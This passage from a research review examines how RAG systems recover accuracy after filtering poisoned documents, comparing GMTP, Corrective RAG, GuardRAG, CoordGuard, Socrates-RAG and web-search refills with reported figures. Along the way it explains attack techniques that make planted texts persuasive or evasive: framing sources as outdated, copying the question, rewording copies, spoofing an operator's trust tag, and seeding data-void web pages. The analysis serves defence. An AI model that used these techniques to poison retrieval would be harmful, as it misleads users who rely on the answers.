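2. It hides each of these words in turn and has another language model, BERT, estimate the probability of the hidden word.
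3. It averages the five lowest probabilities and deletes the document if the average is less than a tenth of what is typical for relevant documents.

Inserted words are often gibberish that no model would predict. On NQ, the average probability was about 29% for relevant documents and 0.02% for poisoned ones.

The system retrieves ten documents and replaces any that GMTP deletes with "similar alternatives". Kim and colleagues planted five texts per question and tested 200 questions from each dataset, with Llama 2 7B answering and GPT-4o judging the replies. DPR and Contriever are two different retrievers:

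| Dataset and retriever | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Clean, GMTP | Attacked, GMTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, DPR | 59.5% | 18% | 56.5% | 60% |
| HotpotQA, DPR | 34.5% | 7% | 35.5% | 34.5% |
| MS MARCO, DPR | 45% | 24% | 43% | 47% |
| NQ, Contriever | 63.5% | 10% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 42% | 10.5% | 44.5% | 41% |
| MS MARCO, Contriever | 71% | 28% | 59.5% | 60.5% |

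In five of the six rows, accuracy under attack with GMTP was within about four points of the undefended clean score, a difference within the margin of error for 200 questions. The exception is MS MARCO with Contriever, where accuracy was 10.5 points lower. The attack didn't cause this drop, because accuracy with GMTP was just as low on clean questions.

The likely cause is that GMTP deleted relevant documents and the system replaced them with less relevant ones. nDCG@10, a standard measure of how highly the relevant documents rank, fell from 0.515 to 0.386 on those clean questions. The model still received ten documents, so counting them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

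It's also unclear how much of the recovery came from refilling. At least five of the ten documents were clean from the start, since at most five were planted. Kim and colleagues don't report results without replacements or explain how the system chose and checked the replacements. A competing filter in the same tests sometimes ended with slightly more poisoned documents than it started with, which suggests that some of its replacements were poisoned.

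GMTP also depends on the attacker using unnatural words. When the attacker optimised only one word per text, GMTP removed about 50% of the retrieved poisoned texts on NQ and 70% on HotpotQA. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may struggle to detect ordinary false articles or biased news, which they didn't test.

### Putting the deleted documents back

Some systems undo the filter when it removes every document. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe a defence that normally retrieves 50 documents, then filters them. If the filter removes all 50, the defence gives the model the unfiltered set and logs a warning.

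Falling back on rejected documents avoids an empty prompt, but it can also give the model the poisoned documents that the filter has just caught. The risk is greatest when all top-k retrieved documents come from the attacker.

That may help explain why the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time with five documents, but only 3% to 4% with ten or more. Accuracy with five documents was only 9% to 17%. Munir and colleagues attribute the five-document results to clustering, which is unreliable with so few documents. But they planted five texts per question, enough to fill all five places, so the fallback may have been restoring poisoned texts that the filter had correctly removed. Fetching the next five documents and filtering those would have given the model a chance of reading genuine evidence.

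## Can evidence from outside the corpus fill the gap?

Outside evidence has restored nearly all the lost accuracy, but only in experiments where someone already knew the right answer and added it to the corpus. Web search doesn't require knowing the answer in advance, but it has helped much less. Poisoned documents can also look so relevant that the system never searches the web.

An outside supplement can work even when the corpus doesn't contain the answer, a case in which refilling is useless. But the operator has to trust whoever supplies the new evidence.

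### Corrective RAG: searching the web when retrieval looks poor

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, designed a system that checks its retrieved documents and searches the web if they look irrelevant. They had ordinary retrieval failures in mind rather than attacks, but a filter that deletes the useful documents causes much the same problem. Corrective RAG works like this:

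1. The system retrieves about ten documents.
2. An evaluator, a small language model trained for this job, gives each document a relevance score from −1 to 1.
3. The system compares the scores with an upper and a lower threshold and chooses one of three actions, described below.
4. It splits the chosen material into short passages, drops those with low scores and gives the model the best of the rest.

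The actions have slightly confusing names, because they describe the retrieval and not the answer:

- Correct: at least one document scores above the upper threshold. The system uses the retrieved documents and doesn't search the web.
- Incorrect: every document scores below the lower threshold. The system discards them all and uses only web results.
- Ambiguous: anything in between. The system uses both.

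For a web search, GPT-3.5 turns the question into keywords, so "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" becomes "Henry Feilden, occupation". The system sends the keywords to Google and prefers pages from Wikipedia, which Yan and colleagues consider more reliable than the web in general.

On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99. The lower threshold is almost at the bottom of the scale, so the system discards all the documents only when the evaluator scores every one of them near the minimum. If even one document scores above 0.59, the system does not search the web.

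### How much did the web add?

Yan and colleagues tested the system on 1,399 PopQA questions about obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. They used two versions of Llama 2 7B, the second of which another team had fine-tuned for answering from retrieved text. They also forced the system to take the same action on every question, which shows what each source of evidence is worth:

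| What the model reads | Llama 2 7B | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents, unprocessed | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Retrieved documents plus web results, with no correction | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| Web results only | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Best passages from the retrieved documents only | 52.4% | 56.7% |
| Best passages from the retrieved documents and the web | 52.7% | 58.0% |
| Full system, choosing an action for each question | 54.9% | 59.8% |

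Replacing the corpus with the web on every question left accuracy about four points below that of ordinary RAG. Searching the web selectively did help, making the full system 2.5 to 3 points more accurate than the version that never searched. But a large part of the total gain came from selecting the best passages in documents the system already had.

Discarding the rejected documents made almost no difference to accuracy. When Yan and colleagues removed the "incorrect" action and treated those questions as ambiguous, the model read the rejected documents along with the web results, and accuracy fell by 0.5 and 0.3 points. With about 1,400 questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

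When the filter has deleted every document, web search should be compared with the model's memory rather than with ordinary RAG. Memory helps little on questions this obscure. Llama 2 7B scored 14.7% on PopQA without documents and 47.0% with web results alone. Measured from that no-document score, the web recovered about nine-tenths of what the corpus had provided. The comparison is rough because the 14.7% comes from another team's experiment, but the gap is too large for that to explain most of it.

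To imitate a poor retriever, Yan and colleagues also removed some of the accurate documents at random and measured accuracy with and without the correction. Accuracy fell in both cases, but more slowly with the correction. The test resembles a filter deleting harmless documents by mistake, so the result is encouraging for such filters, although random removal does less harm than removing the most relevant documents.

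### The 2026 reproduction

The original system depends on a paid search service and older models. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt it in March 2026 with free components. The rebuilt system kept the same evaluator but used Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to write the answers and searched Wikipedia instead of Google. An answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted form of the right name.

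On 1,385 PopQA questions, ordinary RAG scored 51.4% and the rebuilt system scored 54.4%, close to the original's 54.9%. The 54.4% doesn't include web search, so the close match isn't clear evidence of a successful replication. When Yalavarthi added the Wikipedia search, accuracy fell to 53.2%.

The ordinary RAG system also used only the best document, while the corrected one could draw passages from several. Some of the three-point gain may therefore come from using more documents.

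The results for each action, before adding Wikipedia, show where the system had trouble:

| Action | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.4% | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 18.2% | 36.1% |

Searching Wikipedia found a page for 82.3% of the ambiguous questions but raised accuracy on them only from 19.3% to 23.0%. If nothing else had changed, overall accuracy would have risen to about 55.4%, but it reportedly fell to 53.2%. Either the search made other answers worse or the figures come from different runs.

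The reproduction doesn't really test the "incorrect" action, which matters most after an empty result. The system discarded the documents but seems to have answered from memory instead of searching the web. Its answers were correct for 73% of questions about countries and 55% of those about sports, where a good guess is often right, but for none of those about authors, composers or film directors. An operator choosing between memory and a web search would want to know how well the search does on that last group.

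### Why poisoned documents pass the relevance check

The evaluator checks whether a document is relevant to the question, not whether it is true. PoisonedRAG texts are relevant by design, and many begin with a copy of the question.

Yalavarthi's analysis of the evaluator suggests that this test is especially easy for an attacker to pass. For nine question-and-document pairs, he measured how much each word raised or lowered the score. Matching names had the largest effect. For the question about Henry Feilden's occupation, "Henry" raised the score of Feilden's Wikipedia article and lowered the score of an unrelated article about cells. Nine examples can't establish a general rule, but a text that repeats the whole question will contain every name in it.

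Suppose an attacker plants the claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. If the evaluator scores one of the planted texts above the upper threshold, the system labels the retrieval "correct" and doesn't search the web for evidence that could have exposed the attack. It then looks for the most relevant passages, which are likely to include the planted ones.

Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG against Corrective RAG directly:

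| Dataset | ASR, basic attack | ASR, with the retriever's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 78% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 76% | 70% |
| MS MARCO | 74% | 72% |

These rates are 15 to 24 points lower than those against their default system, so the correction may have helped a little. The two systems may also have used different language models, which would affect the comparison. The attack still succeeded on at least 70% of questions, which Zou and colleagues attribute to the relevance of the planted texts.

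A security filter placed before the evaluator could fix this. The evaluator would score only the texts left after the filter removed the poisoned ones, and low scores would trigger a search. RAGuard searches again only when no documents survive, whereas this arrangement could also search when the surviving documents provide too little evidence. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues tested this combination.

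The evaluator would still miss some thin results, because a document can match the question's names without answering it. If the apartment listings left over in the Macungie example mention the town prominently, the evaluator might accept them. The same problem appears with religion questions in the reproduction, where the evaluator most often judged the documents good enough, yet the system answered only 5% of the 40 questions correctly.

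It can also make the opposite mistake, as when it gave a low score to a document that correctly answered "Who directed Titanic?", probably because its training examples included few film titles. On science questions it labelled 88.3% of retrievals ambiguous, so a system using it for these questions would search the web almost every time.

Even a perfectly timed web search works only if someone has published the answer and the search engine finds it. That is a reasonable assumption for Henry Feilden's occupation but not for a company's internal leave policy. The web results must also be trustworthy, and an attacker who poisoned the corpus through Wikipedia may have poisoned those results too.

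### Texts written by the operator

An operator who knows the right answer can simply add it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests this as a final step after RAGForensics has traced and deleted the poisoned texts:

1. A user reports a wrong answer, and the operator finds the right one by having a person check or by asking an advanced language model.
2. A language model writes a text of up to 30 words that states the answer. For a question about the fourth season of *Chicago Fire*, the text says that it has 23 episodes.
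3. The operator wraps the text in a tag that marks it as the latest information.
4. The operator stores the user's question in the corpus as a stand-in for the text. When the retriever finds the question, the system swaps in the text.
5. A new system prompt tells the model that if exactly one relevant text has the tag, it should rely on that text and disregard the others.

The table adds the results of this step, and of retrieving 10 or 20 texts without deleting any, to the earlier figures for the same three attacks:

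| Dataset | 10 texts | 20 texts | 50 texts | Deletion and refill | Deletion, refill and operator's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 6–10% | 10–20% | 14–28% | 52–56% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 8–14% | 10–16% | 10–14% | 40–54% | 96–98% |
| MS MARCO | 22–32% | 30–44% | 34–46% | 80–84% | 100% |

The last column shows that the questions were answerable. On NQ, the system still answered nearly half of them wrong after the attack was gone, and adding one short text corrected them all. This supports the view that the system lacked a clear statement of the answer after filtering. The added text also stopped the few attacks that had survived deletion on HotpotQA, reducing the ASR from 6–12% to zero.

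But the operator supplied the answer, stored it under the exact question, and told the model to believe it. The 100% therefore measures whether the model follows that instruction, not how well a system can find the truth. The researchers also didn't test the operator's text without deletion, so it isn't clear how much the tracing contributed to the final accuracy.

The method can still make corrections last. If a customer reports that a chatbot gives the wrong refund period, staff can check the policy once and protect everyone who asks later. The method doesn't help with an attacked question that no one has reported. If the operator gets the answer from another language model instead of checking, the system depends on that model's memory.

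The tag also creates a risk, because an attacker who learned it could add it to a poisoned text and try to get that text ranked first. When tagged texts contradict each other, the prompt instructs the model to use the one listed first, regardless of its content. The operator can change the tag by editing the prompt, and could also remove it from incoming documents, but the experiments didn't include an attacker who knew the tag.

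### Correct texts without special treatment

If correct texts aren't tagged and the prompt doesn't favour them, they compete with the attacker's texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested this under the name "correct knowledge expansion". For each attacked question, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write five texts supporting the right answer and added them to the corpus, where the attacker had planted only one text per question. They also increased k from five to ten.

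The table shows the ASR before and after, with GPT-4o-mini answering the questions and judging the replies. CorruptRAG has two versions, one built from a fixed template and one that a language model rewrites to sound more natural:

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, template | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 69% → 14% | 97% → 80% | 95% → 81% |
| HotpotQA | 83% → 1% | 98% → 74% | 97% → 74% |
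| MS MARCO | 69% → 17% | 92% → 72% | 96% → 77% |

The defence worked well against PoisonedRAG, although the attack success rate fell to the 1% that the paper highlights only on HotpotQA. It was much less effective against CorruptRAG. With five correct texts and one false text, the model still gave the false answer at least 72% of the time.

CorruptRAG's wording may explain why. For a question about the center of heredity in a cell, the planted text says that many outdated sources name the nucleus, but that the latest data confirm the mitochondrion. Five added texts naming the nucleus don't address the claim that the answer has changed, so a model that follows the planted text could treat them all as outdated.

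The effect doesn't seem to depend on a single word. When the researchers removed "outdated" or "latest" from the template, with no defence in place, the ASR on NQ fell by no more than six points. The operator's tagged text in the RAGForensics experiment also presents one text as newer than the rest, but for the opposite purpose. Language models seem to give such claims a lot of weight, whoever makes them.

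The paper reports only the ASR for this defence, so some of the questions on which the attack failed may still have received wrong answers. Part of the benefit against PoisonedRAG may also have come from retrieving more texts, because the researchers increased k when they added the new ones. That is unlikely to matter for CorruptRAG, whose ASR barely changed as k went from five to 30.

### When a richer corpus crowds out the attack

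PoisonedRAG did much worse on the enlarged corpora in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Those corpora also contained answers written for the attacked questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote five texts per attacked question for the medium corpus and 30 for the large one. Each text began with a copy of the question, a technique attackers also use to rank highly.

On this benchmark, adding five correct texts per question cut the attack success rate of the template version of CorruptRAG on NQ from 89% to 14%. In the other experiment, also with five texts, the rate was still 80%. The difference probably comes from which texts reached the model.

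The benchmark system retrieved only five texts, and the correct ones kept nearly all the planted ones out. The system in the other experiment retrieved ten, so five correct texts left room for five others even if they all ranked at the top. For an operator, this means correct texts help more by keeping a persuasive false text out of the prompt than by contradicting it there.

The rewritten version of CorruptRAG was harder to crowd out:

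| Corpus | ASR on NQ | Accuracy on NQ | ASR on MS MARCO | Accuracy on MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 4% | 96% | 2% |
| 5 correct texts per question | 50% | 36% | 66% | 15% |
| 30 correct texts per question | 20% | 74% | 44% | 36% |

With 30 correct texts for every question, the attack still succeeded on 44% of the MS MARCO questions.

The added texts also raised the baseline for measuring recovery. Without an attack, accuracy on NQ was 82% with the original corpus and 98% with either enlarged one. Under PoisonedRAG, the system scored 65% with the medium corpus, which is 17 points below the no-attack accuracy for the original corpus and 33 points below that for the medium corpus.

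The researchers conclude that enriching a corpus with relevant content can passively make a system more robust. Their results show this only for texts written by someone who already knew the questions and the answers. Covering the 100 attacked NQ questions at the larger scale took 3,000 texts. Covering all 91,535 questions in the dataset the same way would take about 2.7 million, which would more than double the corpus, and users would still ask questions outside the dataset.

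A more realistic version would add several independent reference works on the subjects users ask about, not written to answer particular questions. This might well help, since many NQ questions have only one good source in the corpus. But these works wouldn't begin with the user's question, so they would probably be much worse at outranking the attacker's texts.

### Searching for the record that settles the question

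An operator who doesn't know the answer may still know what kind of document would settle it, such as a land registry entry or a signed contract. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, September 2026) describes a system that searches for such a document when the retrieved evidence conflicts. The system searches the existing corpus, so it is a more selective kind of refill, but the same approach could be used on outside sources.

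The system first lists the competing answers and the facts each one depends on. It picks an unresolved fact that would distinguish between them and writes a search query about that fact rather than the original question. It reads the top three results and can then search once more based on those results. Finally, it answers with citations or abstains.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 48 small fictional worlds of people, archives and vaults, so that the model couldn't answer from memory. The model first saw a provisional notice and several planted pages that all supported the same false answer. The corpus contained an accurate official record, but the first retrieval hadn't found it. That record answered the question directly in half of the worlds, and in the other half it named an archive or a rule that the system needed for a second search.

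The main comparison was with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing ordinary search queries. Both systems had two searches and used the same retriever and answering rules. Zhao and colleagues also ran TrustRAG and RobustRAG, a defence that has the model answer from each document separately and combines the keywords. Neither searched again.

| System | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct when two searches were needed |
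|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates-RAG | 45 | 0 | 3 | 21 of 24 |
| Ordinary queries | 38 | 1 | 9 | 14 of 24 |
| TrustRAG | 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 of 24 |
| RobustRAG | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 of 24 |

The bottom two rows show that choosing better among the retrieved documents can't produce an answer that none of them contains. They aren't a fair ranking of those defences, because the test removed everything the defences could have used, including memory.

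Socrates-RAG beat ordinary queries by 14.6 percentage points. It did better in eight worlds and worse in one, and the two systems tied in the other 39. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven among nine differing results would happen with probability

2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.039.

That is reasonable evidence of a difference, but it rests on nine worlds.

Socrates-RAG's whole advantage came from worlds that needed two searches. In seven of its eight wins, it found an official record, took the name of the archive or rule from it, and put that name in its second query. The ordinary system kept combining the same broad terms and retrieved more of the planted pages. When one search was enough, both systems got all 24 worlds right. So most of the recovery came from searching again with a capable model, and Socrates-RAG added to it in the worlds that needed two searches.

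### Why a different question gets past the poison

A retriever scores each document separately, so adding copies of a planted page doesn't lower the official record's score. The copies can push the record out of the top three only if at least three of them score higher. They do for the original question, because the attacker wrote them for it, but they probably don't for a query about a particular archive rule. In that case, adding more copies wouldn't change the record's rank.

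The query has to ask about something the attacker didn't write about; rewording the question isn't enough. In the CorruptRAG experiments, having a language model paraphrase each NQ question before retrieval reduced PoisonedRAG's ASR only from 69% to 65%, since a paraphrase is still close to the planted text. The benchmark's test of multi-turn conversations is consistent with this. Attacks became less effective when the system rewrote each query using the earlier conversation, and the researchers attribute the drop to the rewriting.

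Zhao and colleagues also offer a guarantee for questions where a sequence of queries about the disputed facts would find the deciding record within the search budget, but repeating or rewording the question would not. A system gets every such question right if it makes those queries, answers correctly whenever it has the record, and otherwise abstains. This is true almost by definition, since it assumes that the right queries exist and that the system makes them.

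A related formula is more informative. If α is the chance of answering correctly once the system has the record, and both systems abstain without it, the difference in accuracy between them is

α × (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are their chances of finding the record. In the experiment, Socrates-RAG found it in 45 worlds and ordinary queries in 38, exactly matching the numbers of correct answers. So α was about 1, and the gain came from finding more records rather than from reading them better.

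The advantage was smaller in two earlier tests of 12 worlds each. When the first documents showed the exact reference numbers to search for, Socrates-RAG solved all 12 and ordinary queries solved 11. When they showed only what type of source to look for, both solved 11. Socrates-RAG also produced 84% more output text than ordinary queries and took 60% longer, although both made the same number of model calls.

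The biggest open question is what happens when the attacker forges the deciding record. Before releasing an answer, the system checks the text of the cited pages for an official final record, or a chain of records leading to one. The planted pages in the experiment repeated the false claim but weren't adapted to the method, so none of them imitated the official record. To guard against forged records, the operator would need to verify where a record came from, for example by checking a real digital signature, because a page's wording can't prove that it is official.

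## Can added documents bring the attack back, and does diversity prevent it?

Added documents can bring the attack back, because an attacker whose texts fill the top five search results may also fill the next five. A system that keeps adding documents until it has enough gives planted texts more chances to get past the filter. Choosing varied documents does little to prevent this, since attackers can vary their texts too.

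Suppose an attacker's M texts fill the top of the ranking, and the filter catches each one with probability d, independently of the others. If the system works down the ranking past all of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − d^M.

If a filter misses each poisoned text independently and catches 90% of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 41% with five planted texts, 65% with ten and 88% with 20. For a filter that catches 99%, the chance is 5%, 10% and 18%. A system that filters the top five texts and then stops has only the five-text risk, however many texts the attacker plants.

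### When CoordGuard's refills revived the attack

In an appendix, Li and colleagues tried to recover the accuracy that CoordGuard loses on clean questions. One version deletes all of the suspicious group except its medoid, the passage most similar to the rest of the group, so the model still gets one passage from the group if it is harmless. Another version also replaces the deleted passages with lower-ranked ones from the retrieved results, some of which may also be planted.

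| What the system does | Accuracy on clean questions | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the whole group (main experiment) | 0.192 | 0.167 |
| Keeps the medoid | 0.277 | 0.488 |
| Keeps the medoid and refills from the ranking | 0.320 | 0.453 |
| Refills at random | 0.301 | 0.427 |
| Deletes exactly the poisoned passages, using an answer key | 0.328 | 0.068 |

Keeping the medoid and refilling restored nearly all the clean accuracy, but it also restored most of the attack's success rate, which was 0.576 with no defence.

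Li and colleagues attribute this to both the medoid and poisoned passages in the deeper ranks. The medoid was probably the main cause, because the ASR was higher without the refill than with it. In a separate test with no filter, they kept the question and clean passages fixed and varied the number of poisoned passages. A single poisoned passage produced an ASR of 0.484, almost exactly the rate with the medoid alone. These results are stronger evidence against keeping part of a suspicious group than against refilling.

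They also tested refilling after deleting the whole group, this time with the planted passages in the searchable corpus. A question's own planted passages turned up again in about 75% of cases, while another attacker's passages reached the refill range in 3% to 5%. Refilling by relevance still gave more correct answers than choosing passages unlike the deleted group (0.403 against 0.232), and the attack success rate was the same under both rules.

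The equal ASRs are surprising because planted passages are highly relevant, so relevance refill should have picked them more often than the dissimilarity rule, which is designed to avoid them. Most likely, the system didn't allow deleted passages to return. Li and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but it would explain why they had to force the deleted group into the refill pool for their next test. When they did, the ASR was 0.759 with relevance refill and 0.097 with the dissimilarity rule.

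The 0.759 probably isn't comparable with the 0.45 to 0.49 in the appendix. If this test, like the main recovery experiment, covered only questions on which the attack had already succeeded, relevance refill let it succeed again on about three-quarters of them.

These cases differ in whether a poisoned passage can get back into the prompt. Operators can easily keep a list of deleted documents and skip them when refilling. But the list doesn't cover planted passages that ranked below the top five, since the filter never examined them. Once the poison was in the corpus, all three planted passages reached the top five in only 20% of cases, so these lower-ranked passages were common. The equal ASRs suggest that they rarely entered the prompt either, but Li and colleagues don't explain why. An operator can't count on the same result without filtering the replacements.

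An attacker could also get around the list by planting several slightly different copies of each text. Skipping documents nearly identical to a deleted one would stop the closest copies without excluding everything on the same subject, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

### Wording, meaning and origin

Documents can be diverse in at least three ways:

- Wording: they use different words. "Tim Cook runs OpenAI" and "OpenAI's chief executive is Tim Cook" differ in wording but make the same claim.
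- Meaning: they say different things. One text might describe Cook's appointment and another an interview with him as OpenAI's chief executive, although both support the same false answer.
- Origin: different people or organisations produced them without copying each other or a common source.

Agreement between documents is much stronger evidence when they have independent origins. If three independent reports are each wrong 10% of the time, all three are wrong together only 0.1% of the time. If one person wrote all three, they could all be wrong together 10% of the time, or always if that person is an attacker. An attacker can easily use a language model to vary the wording and meaning of their texts, but the texts still come from a single source.

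The two standard ways to make search results more varied don't check origin. Near-duplicate removal, which GuardRAG also uses, keeps only the higher-ranked of two almost identical documents. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998, builds the set one document at a time. At each step, it picks the document D with the highest value of

λ × Sim(D, Q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(D, D′),

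where Q is the question and the maximum is over the documents D′ that it has already picked. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts compared with novelty.

Li and colleagues tried MMR and near-duplicate removal on attacked NQ questions. Neither brought the attack success rate below 0.54, compared with 0.576 without a defence. On clean questions, MMR lowered accuracy from 0.328 to 0.307, while near-duplicate removal left it unchanged.

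Near-duplicate removal fails because planted texts can support the same answer without being nearly identical. Even when they are nearly identical, it keeps one of them, which is often enough for the attack to succeed. MMR has a similar problem because it chooses its first document by relevance alone, and the most relevant document is often a planted one.

After that, MMR has the same drawback as the dissimilarity rule, because it penalises honest documents on the same subject too. Suppose it has already picked a planted text about who runs OpenAI and must choose between three candidates, with these invented similarities:

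| Candidate | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the planted text | MMR score, λ = 0.7 | MMR score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another planted text | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.348 | 0.020 |
| An article naming Sam Altman | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.335 | 0.025 |
| An article about OpenAI's offices | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.285 | 0.075 |

With λ at 0.7, MMR picks the second planted text. Lowering λ to 0.5 makes it pick the article about the offices instead. It doesn't pick the article with the right answer at either setting.

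### Rewording makes the attack stronger

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, measured how much rewording helps an attacker. For each question, they planted six texts supporting the same false answer, either as near-identical copies or as reworded versions. The reworded texts had an average overlap of about 0.3, measured as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

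A filter that flagged an overlap of 0.6 or more caught all the copies and none of the reworded texts. Comparing embeddings worked better, but catching more of the reworded texts meant flagging more honest documents on the same topic:

| Cosine similarity needed to flag a pair | Groups of copies caught | Groups of reworded texts caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
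| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The last column understates the effect on a whole set of results, because five documents make ten pairs. If the pairs were independent, about 17% of honest same-topic sets would contain at least one flagged pair at a rate of 1.8%, and about 72% would at a rate of 12.1%.

Lee and Kim then tested how a model responds to copies and to reworded texts. Each prompt contained six planted passages, along with two that supported the right answer and two fillers. Over 500 questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were copies and 22.8% when they were reworded. It may have treated differently worded texts as separate sources.

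Copies still did a lot of harm, as the model answered only 16.4% of questions correctly with them, compared with 19.2% with reworded texts. With copies, it more often abstained or gave a wrong answer other than the attacker's. Lee and Kim required an exact match with the right answer or the attacker's, which lowers both measured accuracy and attack success compared with the substring matching used in many other experiments.

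Embeddings don't show where documents came from either. Jung and colleagues showed with CamoDocs that an attacker can spread planted texts apart in embedding space, so a varied set of documents may still have a single author.

### Can an attacker split the group?

Filters like GuardRAG delete planted texts because they are close together, so an attacker might try to split them up. Jiao and colleagues tested this in two ways, with five planted texts per question:

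| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, GuardRAG | Poisoned documents deleted | Accuracy with GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in two groups, of three and two | 76% | 6% | 99% | 88% |
| Texts chosen to evade GuardRAG | 77% | 23% | 72% | 64% |

Splitting the texts into two groups barely worked, because GuardRAG must nearly always have put all five in the same group. It deletes only one group per question, so if it had kept the two apart, it could have deleted at most three of the five texts, or 60%, but it deleted 99%. The texts differed in meaning, but they were about the same question and supported the same answer.

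The second attack did more damage. The attacker wrote 15 candidate texts and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that were far apart but still ranked highly. Under this attack, at least 13% of replies contained neither the right answer nor the attacker's. An attacker would need detailed knowledge of the defence, which is plausible when the operator uses a published method.

Li and colleagues found something similar when their planted passages supported one false answer with incompatible evidence. With no defence, this raised the ASR from 0.558 to 0.678, but with CoordGuard the ASR stayed at about 0.15. CoordGuard usually still groups passages that name the same person or place, even when their evidence conflicts. Weakening the coordination between passages worked better against the filter, with an ASR of 0.290.

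### When honest sources agree

The same closeness can get honest documents deleted. Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on clean questions after adding either near-identical copies of correct passages or paraphrases of them:

| Documents retrieved | Accuracy | Harmless documents deleted | Removed as near-duplicates, per question | Removed as a suspicious group, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
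| Original | 90% | 11.4% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| With near-identical copies | 90% | 27.2% | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| With paraphrases | 72% | 35.6% | 0.00 | 3.56 |

Copies did no harm because near-duplicate removal dropped the extras and kept one. The paraphrases were too different for that step to remove, but similar enough to form a suspicious group, which GuardRAG then deleted.

If an operator adds good sources that all confirm the right answer, GuardRAG may treat them as a coordinated attack, which is a serious problem for recovery. Several honest reports of the same fact will often look like paraphrases of each other.

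### Refilling from the web

A system such as Corrective RAG can search the web for replacement documents, but attackers can publish there too. The risk is probably highest for subjects with little reliable coverage, which are also those where a corpus is most likely to run out of good documents.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this on the live web. A data void is a topic on which little or nothing exists online. They invented harmless false claims for 56 such topics and published one page about each. One page gave a made-up reason why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

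Of the 504 answers, 31% cited the planted page, used its content or listed it as a source. For the aircraft page, it was eight answers out of nine. The website's visibility mattered most:

| Where the page was | Answers in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| On an established website, over six years old | 56% |
| On a new website that the researchers submitted to Google | 29% |
| On a new website that they didn't submit | 0% |

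An answer could cite a planted page and warn the user about it, so these figures aren't attack success rates. But only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used a planted page included a warning or expressed doubt. Sceptical questions made warnings more common but had no clear effect on whether the page appeared.

Guerra and colleagues chose topics with almost no competing pages and used questions that included the invented terms or claims, so the rates for ordinary questions may be much lower. But they published only one page per topic. Several pages that appeared to confirm each other might do better, but the researchers didn't test this.

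A lone page can also escape group-based filters such as CoordGuard and GuardRAG. Guerra and colleagues point out that defences which compare independent sources have few to compare in a data void.

Other reports fit this pattern. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly failed. *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules* (India TV News) reports that major AI services began repeating a BBC reporter's false claim to be a champion hot-dog eater less than 24 hours after it appeared on the reporter's own site. Google has since clarified that its spam rules cover attempts to manipulate AI search results.

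A more ordinary version of the problem occurs when people ask chatbots about shopping. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a test by the company Podqi that covered about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. Smaller brands, which probably have fewer reliable pages about them, were the most affected.

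Unusual questions are also common. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* cites a Google statement that about 15% of searches in 2025 were new, though many of those would have been about well-covered subjects.

Web results also change over time, so a search that was safe yesterday may return a planted page today. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for this situation. It checks which documents support or contradict each other and keeps a consistent set. It also treats the system's previous answer as evidence that new documents must outweigh before the answer changes. That could protect a correct answer from a sudden attack, but presumably it could also delay the correction of a false one.

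### Can an operator verify independent origins?

An operator could try to keep coordinated documents out of the corpus, but Pathak and Sharma argue in *Coverage Is Not Containment* (August 2026) that this approach has a fundamental limit.

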